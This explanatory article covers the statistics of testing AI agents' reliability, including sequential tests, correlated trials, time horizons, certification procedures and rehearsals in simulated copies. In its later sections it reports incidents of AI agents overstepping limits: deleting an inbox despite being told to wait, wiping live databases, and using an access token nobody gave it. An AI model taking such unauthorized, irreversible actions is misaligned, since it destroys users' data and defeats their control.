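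$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{0.01}{0.10}\right)^{f}=1.1^{s}\times0.1^{f}.$$

Each success raises this ratio by 10%, and each failure divides it by ten. The tester accepts the agent if the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/20. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time or less has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs.

An agent that never fails is accepted after 32 pilots, slightly more than the 29 in the fixed test, but this test can continue after a failure, which the agent can offset with about 24 more successes. Two failures in the first 18 pilots end the test, so an agent that succeeds half the time is usually rejected after about four. Acceptance shows only that the agent's success rate is above 90%, not that it reaches 99%, and an agent with a 95% success rate may be accepted or rejected.

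A tester can safely check the results after every pilot here because the limits of 20 and 1/20 account for repeated checking. Without such limits, a tester can inflate the success rate by stopping when the results look good. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and its tester stops as soon as successes outnumber failures. Half of these tests end after one pilot with a reported success rate of 100%, and the average across all tests is 79%.

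A plan that looks more rigorous has the same problem. The tester runs 29 pilots and, if the agent fails one, extends the test to 46 with one failure allowed, then to 61 with two and 76 with three. Each test on its own would pass an agent that succeeds 90% of the time with a probability below 5%, but the whole sequence would pass it with a probability of about 10%.

Developers may also adjust the agent's instructions after a failure and start counting again. Even if the adjustments do nothing, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will produce a run of 29 successes after about 200 pilots on average. Developers can reduce the risk of mistaking such a run for reliability by deciding in advance how many pilots the final version must pass and by reporting the failed rounds.

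### Thirty runs of the same task

All these calculations assume independent trials. Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks, because the features of a task that make the agent fail once may make it fail every time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

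Suppose an operator runs $m$ attempts at each task, $n$ attempts in total. If a share $\rho$ of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks, the average success rate is only as precise as it would be with

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

attempts at separate tasks. If the mixed third of METR's tasks each succeeded half the time, $\rho$ would be two thirds. Five tasks with six attempts each would then be worth about seven separate tasks, and not 30. In the worst case, where every attempt at a task has the same outcome, 30 flawless runs on five tasks count as five successes and allow a failure rate of up to 45%.

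For the database migration, the choice of records matters as much as the number. If 1% of customer records contain a character that the new tables reject, a random sample of 30 will miss the problem 74% of the time. The agent may be even less likely to find it if it tests the first 30 records in the table and they all come from one country. An operator who suspects that certain records will fail should include them deliberately and keep a separate random sample to estimate the overall failure rate.

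Using a second copy of the model as a checker doesn't restore independence. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents built on the same model, because such agents tend to fail together. If an agent and its checker each miss 10% of corrupted records, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same records. Different models can also make the same mistakes, as the three coding models did when they agreed on forecasts that were mostly wrong.

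Agreement between runs can be misleading. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) points out that when a model's most frequent answer is wrong, more samples make that answer look more certain. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of 11 answers is right 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers is right about 2% of the time.

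### Long tasks and repeated tasks

Piloting one step gives little evidence of how reliably an agent can complete a task with many steps. If a migration has twenty steps and the agent succeeds at each one 99% of the time, independently, its chance of completing the whole migration is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. To complete it 99% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of 99.95% per step. Showing that rate for a single step takes nearly 6,000 successes in a row, about the number of steps in 299 full migrations.

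The 82% figure assumes that steps fail independently, and it could be too low or too high if they don't. An agent will do better if it notices and repairs its mistakes, or if its failures are concentrated in a few bad runs. It may do worse if small errors in the early steps make the later ones harder. Testing the whole sequence is therefore better than multiplying the success rates of its steps.

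An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will succeed eight times in a row only $0.9^8=43\%$ of the time, so an operator who sees one failure in eight runs has no good reason to doubt a claim of 90% reliability. Agents with the same average can also differ in consistency. Suppose one agent succeeds at every task 90% of the time, while another always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and never at the rest. Both average 90%, but on a randomly chosen task the first has a 43% chance of eight straight successes and the second has a 90% chance. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all of an agent's repeated trials succeed, as well as the average.

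### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times to study this difference. They divide reliability into four groups, with twelve metrics in all.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome across runs; same types of action; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Success despite faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
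| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this does |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. It used 165 assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. It also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer service simulation, that earlier researchers had checked for errors.

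Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety so that a good average can't hide rare disasters.

All 15 models often solved a task in some runs but failed it in others. For a task with an observed success rate $\hat p$, the outcome-consistency score is $(2\hat p-1)^2$. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Over many runs, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With only five runs, chance raises the average score, so an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more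 ways of solving a task. According to the published paper, readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so it is safer not to rely on the preprint's figures for this metric.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The agents stated their confidence after finishing each task, so these results concern judgements of completed work, not forecasts. The results are consistent with the forecasting studies, where correcting an agent's average confidence was easier than teaching it to predict which attempts would fail.

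Although perfect accuracy would also make an agent perfectly consistent, Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. An operator can learn to keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but not if its failures change from run to run.

The benchmarks are also too small to rule out rare failures. Even if an agent passed every run, its failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 11% with 26 tasks, or 1.8% with 165. Rabanser and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that through trial flights alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe. Aviation standards also require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, which a language model does not.

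### How much shorter a task must be

An operator can also get higher reliability by giving the agent easier work. To estimate how much easier the work must be, METR measures how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person, then fits a curve relating task length to the agent's success rate. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that rate is 80%.

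| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% means choosing tasks about four to ten times shorter. It can also change which agent is best. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, is twice that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its 80% horizon is shorter.

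These models came out between November 2025 and April 2026, and newer ones may have longer horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities in this work are getting harder to measure.

Even an 80% success rate is far below what an irreversible task may require. Extending the fitted curves to 99% would give a horizon of about four minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6, but these numbers shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

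The shape of the curve is also uncertain in that range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Cutting a five-hour task to 30 minutes should therefore help an agent a lot, but cutting a 30-minute task to three minutes may barely help. If an operator splits the 30-minute task into ten pieces that are each almost as hard as the whole, the agent could become less reliable.

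Time horizons depend on how researchers analyse the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons may also be shorter in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares estimates based on METR's horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the 80% estimates 33 and 41 times too long. That is one commentator's calculation, and part of the gap comes from differences between test conditions and real ones. An operator can use time horizons to choose which tasks to pilot, but not to replace the pilots.

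### Procedures that come with a guarantee

Mouzouni's procedure certifies a system's answers through repeated sampling:

1. The tester asks the system each question several times, say ten, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and ranks them by frequency.
2. For a set of questions with known answers, the tester records how far down the ranking the first acceptable answer appears.
3. The reliability level is the number of questions whose most frequent answer was acceptable, divided by the number of questions plus one. If 90 out of 99 were acceptable, the level is 90%.

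The tester can use the same data to work out how many of the top-ranked answers to keep so that the set includes an acceptable one with, say, 90% probability. This guarantee holds whatever mistakes the system makes, if the new questions resemble the test questions. But the guarantee allows the procedure to flag that the right answer may not be among the samples, and for some systems the procedure does this even when all ten answers agree, so the guarantee then gives little information about any single question.

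Across five models and five benchmarks, estimated reliability levels ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on a general-knowledge test to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on a test of common misconceptions. The 95% lower bounds were 1.5 to 8.5 points below these estimates, so none of these systems could have shown 99% reliability.

Mouzouni also reports two shortcuts that didn't work. A rule for stopping once the most frequent answer was clear needed at least 53 samples, far more than most testers would pay for. And a language model used as the judge approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers, so replacing the known answers with a model's judgments would undermine the certificate. The experiments tested single answers, not long tasks. An operator might apply the method to an agent's migration plans, which the agent can generate ten times without changing the database, but not to the live migration.

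*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses pilot tasks to decide which answers an organization can release without human review. In this setup, one AI system proposes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first system can revise its answer for a limited number of rounds. The organization has to choose the passing score and the maximum number of rounds.

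During the pilot, the procedure assigns each task a passing score at random, and human experts judge the answers that pass. The pilot ends after a fixed number of expert judgements, whether they are favourable or not, which prevents anyone from stopping at a convenient moment. For each candidate rule, Cho and Sun then calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the organization's limit $\alpha$. If the experts found $B$ errors in $R$ released answers, this is

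$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(R,\alpha)\le B\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(R,\alpha)$ is the number of errors in $R$ independent answers that are each wrong with probability $\alpha$. With no errors it is $(1-\alpha)^R$, the formula for a flawless run of pilots. A single rule with a 5% limit therefore needs 59 released answers without an error. Comparing many rules gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck, so the procedure demands stronger evidence from each. With five passing scores to choose from, 112 flawless answers are enough to approve a rule that allows the maximum number of rounds.

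The procedure picks the approved rule that seems to release the most answers. If it can't approve any, people review everything. The error rate among released answers stays within the limit at the chosen confidence level, even though the organization used the same pilot data to approve the rules and choose between them.

In a test on questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as expert judgements accumulated. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well under the 5% limit. Simpler rules that trusted consistently high scores either broke the limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers. The guarantee was useful, but experts still had to handle about three quarters of the questions.

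Cho and Sun also show that the number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true error rate and the limit. Against a 5% limit, a system with a 4% error rate needs roughly four times as many judgements as one with a 3% error rate. They prove that choosing which answers to check more cleverly cannot avoid this growth. For the same reason, an agent that is 99% reliable will find it hard to prove that it is.

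Both procedures provide evidence only about the system that the operator tested. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, instructions or tools change, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. A company that moves its migration agent to a new model could base its initial estimate of reliability on 299 successes with the old model, giving them less weight the more the two models differ. A few new pilots could then show that the new model is much worse, but they could not show that it fails as rarely as the old one.

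## Does success in a rehearsal carry over to the real task?

An agent can rehearse a task thousands of times without touching a customer's record, so the main limit is now how closely the rehearsal resembles the real task, rather than the number of trials. Roboticists worked on this problem before language-model agents existed, because a robot that learns its limits by trial and error may wreck itself.

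### How a robot scores its own plan

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a method that lets a robot assess a task before starting it. It splits confidence into five factors, so a low score points to a cause.

| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the robot understand what the user wants? |
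| Model and data validity | Does its model of the world match what it observes? |
| Solver quality | Is its way of planning good enough for this task? |
| Outcome assessment | If it follows its plan, how good are the likely results? |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks go? |

So far they have worked out how to calculate only solver quality and outcome assessment. Their example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. The truck loses 100 points for each time step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 when it arrives. Its software assesses the likely outcome in five steps:

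1. It works out a policy, which is a rule for choosing a turn at every junction, from a model of how the truck and the gang move.
2. It simulates the delivery 10,000 times under that policy and adds up the points in each run.
3. An evaluator, such as the dispatcher, sets a standard. Here the standard is zero points, which the truck meets if it escapes the gang and arrives within ten steps.
4. The software averages the points by which runs beat the standard, counting the other runs as zero. This gives $U$. It averages the shortfalls in the same way to get $D$.
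5. It reports $(U-D)/(U+D)$, which ranges from −1 (no confidence) to 1 (full confidence).

For example, if half the runs beat the standard by 25 points and half miss it by 5, then $U$ is 12.5, $D$ is 2.5 and the score is 0.67. In one road network, the task was so hard that the gang caught the truck slightly more often than not, and the truck scored below zero even though it followed the best possible policy.

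This score is closely related to the commitment threshold. Suppose a successful migration gains 1, a failed one loses 9, and the standard is zero. If $p$ is the chance of success, then $U=p$ and $D=9(1-p)$, so the score is positive exactly when $p$ is above 90%. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time would score 0.69, and one that succeeds half the time would score −0.8.

However, tasks that could go wrong in very different ways can get the same score. A 99% chance of gaining 1 with a 1% chance of losing 33 scores 0.5, and so does a 25% chance of gaining 9 with a 75% chance of losing 1. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving extra weight to large shortfalls, which seems essential if the rare loss is a company's only database.

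The more basic problem is that all 10,000 runs use the robot's own model. If the real gang rides faster than the simulated one, the extra runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The model validity factor should expose this, but it is one of the three factors that nobody can yet calculate within this method.

### Reassessing during a mission

A robot can at least notice when its model stops matching the world. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, simulate the mission in advance and store the probability of everything the robot might observe at each time step. During the mission, the robot compares each observation $e$ with the stored prediction $p$ and calculates a surprise index,

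$$SI(e)=\int_{p(x)<p(e)}p(x)\,dx,$$

which is the total probability of all the observations that the model considered even less likely. A value near zero means that the robot has seen something its model almost ruled out. If the index falls below 0.05, the robot simulates the rest of the mission again from its current position and reports a new level of confidence.

Conlon and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that carried supplies to one of three destinations. Craters could disable it, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot headed for whichever destination it was most confident of reaching. Each version attempted 100 deliveries with fixed obstacles and 100 in which the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot being told.

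When the obstacles were fixed, a robot that assessed its chances once did as well as one that kept reassessing, and both made significantly more deliveries than a robot that picked destinations at random. When the obstacles moved, the reassessing robot significantly outperformed both others. Its confidence also fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them.

These were favourable conditions for a rehearsal. The robot's simulator used the same rules of motion as the test environment and was wrong only about where the obstacles were. The robot could see those from ten squares away. If a robot had a wrong model of its own steering, its predictions would keep failing, and each new simulation would repeat the mistake.

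The same rule would suit a migration that runs in batches. If the copy rejected no records and the live tables reject three of the first hundred, the agent should stop and find out why before it starts the second batch. But the rule helps only if the agent can notice the difference while stopping is still useful, as a delivery robot can when it reaches the edge of a crater field. An agent that deletes a database in a single command would notice only after the data was gone.

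### Simulating a whole day before driving it

In November 2026, Hu, Li and colleagues tested rehearsal with language-model agents in *DynaDrive-Bench*. The agents plan a person's day of driving, including when to leave, which route to take and where to park or charge, in a simulated city where traffic, crashes and queues change by the minute. An agent finishes the day if everyone gets home, all the errands are done and the car has enough energy for the next day's commute. A finished day scores up to 100, and the score halves for every 10% of extra time and expense compared with a reference plan made with full knowledge of the day. An unfinished day scores 0.

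Hu and colleagues first tested an ordinary planning program with no language model. For each of 144 days, it picked the best schedule according to the forecast. All 144 schedules would have worked if the day had gone as forecast, but only 113 (78.5%) worked when the simulator played out the day. Of the 31 failures, 21 came from missed appointments and 6 from too little energy for the next day. The program completed only 38% of the 50 days labelled hard, which is expected, since Hu and colleagues chose days on which its schedule had failed or run short of energy.

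They then built SimAct, a tool that makes the agent simulate before it acts. The agent proposes up to four plans, and the tool simulates each one to the end of the day in a copy of the city that contains only what the agent could know, such as typical traffic and the crashes it has already seen. The tool recommends the best plan that finishes the day, but the agent can choose another. The agent has to simulate at the start and after any departure from its plan, and it can't give up while some simulated plan still works.

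| Agent | Score without SimAct | Score with SimAct | Unfinished days without | Unfinished days with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 50.7 | 59.7 | 1 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.2 | 53.5 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.3 | 53.1 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.3 | 62.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.6 | 37.5 | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.5 | 44.3 | 71 | 29 |
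| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 15.1 | 30.9 | 29 | 10 |

The average score rose from 34.6 to 48.2, and unfinished days fell from 155 to 70. Days that failed only because the car lacked energy for the next morning fell from 94 to 17. But the agents read 1.7 to 3.3 times as much text.

The gain depended on running the plans in the simulator. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to predict the results of its plans without the simulator, its score fell from 29.6 to 24.1. GPT-6 Luna scored 34.0 that way, compared with 44.3 with the full tool. However, SimAct ranked plans by the benchmark's own formula for time, lateness and money, and the agents' instructions left out its weights. When the tool ranked plans only by whether they finished, how late they ran and what the user had asked for, a little over half of the average gain remained. The rest came from the scoring formula, which a real user couldn't supply.

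GPT-6 Sol, already the most reliable agent, is the exception that matters most for irreversible tasks. With SimAct, its unfinished days rose from one to four. That could be chance, but its punctuality for fixed appointments also fell from 93% to 75% because it left home later. The forecast copy showed that it had been leaving too early, so it gave up the extra time that had protected it from delays outside the forecast. Its score still improved because the reduced waiting outweighed the added lateness. An agent doing an irreversible task, such as migrating a database, might want to keep that kind of margin.

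Forcing GPT-6 Sol to follow the tool's recommendation was worse still, lowering its score from 50.7 to 40.6. The model's own decisions about when to leave were better than those based on the forecast. So a simulation can improve an agent's plan even if it is a poor substitute for the agent's judgement.

The experiment also shows why passing a test by a small margin isn't enough. The instructions allowed the car to end the day short of the next day's energy requirement by up to 10% of a minimum reserve. The Claude models planned to use almost all of this allowance and repeatedly exceeded it by a little. Deleting the sentence about the allowance, without changing the scoring, cut such failures by Claude Sonnet 5.5 from an average of 6.3 to 2 on a set of 60 days.

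### Predicted and observed consequences

SimAct rehearses a plan to the end. A quicker check is to have a language model predict the result of one action at a time. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on office-style computer tasks and simulated household chores under three conditions. The models received no predictions, could ask for them, or had to submit each action to a predictor that could block it and make them revise it.

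Optional predictions did little to improve safety. On the computer tasks, agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of attempts. They usually changed their action afterwards, but at most 20% of the changes made the action safer. Compulsory predictions raised the safety score for all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used 6.3 times as much text. On the household tasks, compulsory predictions raised the share of attempts confirmed as both successful and safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but lowered it for the other three models.

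One possible reason is that the predictions were poor. In a separate test of seven predictors, several recognized far fewer risks when they lay beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy could still be high, because most actions are harmless and a predictor can score well by predicting no harm.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the predictions with facts. They ran each proposed action in a sandbox and told the agent what had happened there. They also tried feeding it useless or false predictions. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the computer tasks, with both scores out of 100:

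| What the agent received before acting | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Predicted consequences | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Consequences observed in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| Irrelevant text in place of the prediction | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Predictions turned into their opposite | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Observed consequences were no better than predicted ones, and irrelevant text scored higher on safety than either. Much of the safety gain seems to come from interrupting the agent, regardless of what it then reads. The last row shows that a safety score can be misleading by itself, since an agent that completes almost nothing has few opportunities to break a rule.

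This seems to contradict SimAct, where running the plan was much better than predicting its results. The most likely explanation is the length of the rehearsal. The sandbox verified one action, and the agent could still do something unsafe three actions later, whereas SimAct showed how the whole day would end. The agents also misused correct information. Zhao and colleagues describe cases in which an agent took a forecast of no risk as confirmation of its plan and went ahead without checking further. This favours rehearsing the entire migration and deciding in advance what result would stop it.

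### How good does the copy have to be?

Suppose a rehearsal passes every migration that would succeed, but also passes a share $m$ of those that would fail. If the chance of success was $p$ before the rehearsal, then after a pass it is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)m}.$$

The migrating agent in the earlier example starts at 83.6%. A rehearsal can miss up to 57% of failures and still bring the agent to a threshold of 90%, but to reach 99% it can miss no more than 5%. So a rough copy of the real task is often good enough when the stakes are moderate, but almost useless when they are extreme.

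Rehearsals alone can't measure $m$, because it depends on what happens afterwards in the real system. By the arithmetic for flawless pilots, 95% confidence that $m$ is below 5% would require 59 real failures, all caught by the rehearsal, and no operator wants that many failed migrations. An operator can instead plant known faults in the copy and count how many the rehearsal catches, but this measures the catch rate only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

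In the driving experiment, the planning program's schedules passed the paper check on all 31 days that they went on to fail, so $m$ was 100%, the worst possible value, and a pass was no evidence of success. The program had picked each schedule because it did well on the forecast. An agent that keeps editing its migration script until the rehearsal passes does something similar, and it should run the final version on a second copy that it hasn't used for editing.

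### A real task that is larger than the test

Summer Yue works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an agent program running on her computer, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she agreed. According to Fortune (2026), the agent deleted her whole inbox. The screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show it running a command to discard everything older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep. Yue told it to stop several times within three minutes, then ran to the computer to stop it herself.

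She had tested the agent for weeks on a small practice inbox, and it had always waited for permission. In the post that Willison reproduces, she says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software condenses the older part of a long session to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost when this happened. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her as saying that weeks of success had made her overconfident.

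Another hundred runs on the practice inbox or a pilot on twenty real emails would not have caught this problem, because no run would have been long enough to trigger compaction. If Yue had asked the agent for a forecast, it would probably have considered how well it sorts email, which it does well enough. Rehearsing on a full-sized copy of the inbox or padding the practice inbox with junk until compaction occurred could have exposed the problem.

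Conlon and colleagues' approach would also have limited the damage. The weeks of practice gave reason to expect that the agent would delete nothing without approval, so the first deletion should have been treated as a surprise and halted the run. A separate program would have had to watch for deletions, because the agent had lost the instruction to get approval first and so had no reason to find them surprising.

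### Conditions that the copy leaves out

A copy can be the right size and still lack something that affects the result. The clearest measurements come from a robotic laboratory at Google. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) built a virtual copy of its bench that tracks every container, pipette tip and volume of liquid (*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*). The software runs an agent's instructions on this copy first and sends them to the robot only if they pass.

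In one case, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, and the agent switched to seven tips. The real robot would have detected the problem only on impact.

But the simulator treats liquids as quantities to be added and subtracted, so it can't predict how they behave physically. In one experiment, an agent tried to halve the concentration of four dyes at each of 11 steps. For three of the dyes, the real concentration fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 per step instead of 2. Dense dye had settled at the bottom of the wells, so the robot carried about 70% of it forward each time instead of 50%. A person found the cause on video, and after the agent changed the height of the pipette tips, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. In another experiment, a film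 of dye inside the tips added 41% to a 12-microlitre dose.

No number of simulated runs would have revealed either fault. The agent traced the film by keeping different tips dry in real trials and seeing the discrepancy move with them. These trials used coloured water, so mistakes did little harm. An agent can use a rehearsal to remove the errors that the simulation reproduces, then run a low-stakes pilot to look for the rest.

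The driving agents also could not rehearse for some events, because SimAct's copy of the city could not include unannounced road closures, sudden overflows at car parks or changes of mind by the user. Even the best agent scored 37.5 points below the reference plan. An operator can add some rare conditions to a rehearsal, as Rabanser and colleagues do when they test agents with faulty tools and reworded instructions. For a migration, the operator might cut the network connection halfway through the rehearsal or have a script place orders while the tables change.

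### Easy tests and lenient marking

A rehearsal can also mislead because of who sets it and who marks it. An agent that picks its own test records might choose easy ones, such as customers with short English names and complete addresses. A weak agent would pass that test almost as often as a competent one. Weak agents can also pass if the marker approves failed work. Mouzouni found that a language model used as a judge approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers. An agent that marks its own rehearsal would also pass wrongly if it mistook dropping its bread for eating it.

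The earlier example shows how much these faults matter. The agent has a 70% chance of being competent, and it succeeds 98% of the time if competent and 50% if weak. The table gives its true chance of completing the real migration after it passes three tests, assuming that a judge's rate for wrong answers also applies to failed migrations.

| Kind of test | Chance that a weak agent passes one | Chance of real success after three passes |
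|---|---|---|
| As hard as the real task, marked correctly | 50% | 95.4% |
| As hard, but the judge approves 38% of failures | 69% | 91.9% |
| As hard, but the judge approves 94% of failures | 97% | 84.5% |
| Easy records, marked correctly | 95% | 84.5% |

With no tests, the figure is 83.6%, so three passes on easy records add less than one percentage point, and the agent should still decline at a threshold of 90%. If it took those passes at face value, it would believe its chance of success was 95.4%, commit, and lose 0.55 on average.

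Both faults are easy to correct when the task has a definite right answer. A program can draw the test records at random and compare the results with the originals, without the agent's involvement in either step. When success is a matter of judgement, the faults are harder to correct, but a person could mark a sample of the agent's rehearsals and measure how often the agent marks itself too generously.

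### When the test reaches the live system

In the July 2026 incident, an agent was comparing database structures when it told the Prisma tool to use a live database as its disposable one. Antipov reports that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair problems by itself. Prisma wiped the tables, then began to rebuild them from an outdated folder of migrations. Two tables disappeared completely because the folder had no record of them. The account comes from the developer's Reddit post.

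Comparing the two addresses would have caught the error. A password that worked only on a separate test database would have prevented it even if the agent had never compared them. A forecast would not have helped, because the agent believed it was working with a disposable database. Starting with a small attempt would not have helped either, because the first run wiped everything. Even previewing changes could have failed, because the command that did the damage was part of a preview.

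PocketOS, whose agent deleted its production database in April, had a separate test environment. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing routine work in the test environment when a password problem stopped it. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane had created to manage web addresses, without knowing that it also allowed the holder to delete live data.

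The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A rehearsal would not have protected against this mistake, because the agent was already working in the test environment, where a rehearsal would take place. A forecast that it would succeed could even have been correct, since it set out to delete a volume and did. The agent needed to look up which systems used the volume, which would have changed nothing and would probably have revealed the mistake.

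Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says that the system carried out the request because it had a valid token, and that Railway has since recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reports that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway now allows 48 hours for both. This greatly reduces the loss when an agent is wrong about which system it is in, though it doesn't make the agent more competent.

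In August, an agent reportedly deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory during a test of deletion safeguards (Tom's Hardware, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*). The same month, another agent reportedly mistook a home directory for a temporary backup (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*). In September, Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*). *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy, but a link inside the copy led to the real files.

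A simple comparison of addresses would have missed the problem in that last case, because the agent was in the right folder. An operator can test for hidden connections by placing a harmless marker file in the live system and having the agent search for it from inside the copy. If the agent can read the marker, the copy isn't sealed and the rehearsal shouldn't start. The search must be read-only, because a trial deletion could damage the live system. It must also try every password and token the agent could find, because the PocketOS agent reached the live database with one that nobody had given it for the task.

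## Do agents test when they should, and learn from the results?

To benefit from a self-test, an agent has to run it when the stakes and the odds justify it, then use the result to revise its estimate of its own competence. An agent might do only one of these, such as running a test but ignoring a failure, or learning well from results but never seeking them out. The choice to test is easier to measure, because researchers can build small games in which they know the best move.

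### A game with a known best move

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a version of Pandora's Box, a problem from economics. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. On each turn, the agent can either check a box or commit to one. Checking reveals whether the prize is inside but multiplies the final payoff by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Committing ends the game. An agent that checks twice and then picks the right box gets $\gamma^2$, so the lower $\gamma$ is, the more each check reduces the payoff.

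Let $q$ be the probability that the prize is in the most likely box of the remaining set $S$, and let $S'$ be the set without that box. The value of playing well from here is

$$V(S)=\max\{\,q,\;\gamma\,[\,q+(1-q)\,V(S')\,]\,\},$$

where $V=1$ if only one box is left. The agent should commit if the first term is larger and check the most likely box if the second is. Ding and colleagues also give a shorter rule, to commit when $q$ is above $\gamma$, but this is exact only for two boxes. With three boxes at 78%, 11% and 11% and a discount of 0.8, the short rule recommends a check. A check is worth only 0.8 × (0.78 + 0.22 × 0.8) = 0.76, so the agent should commit.

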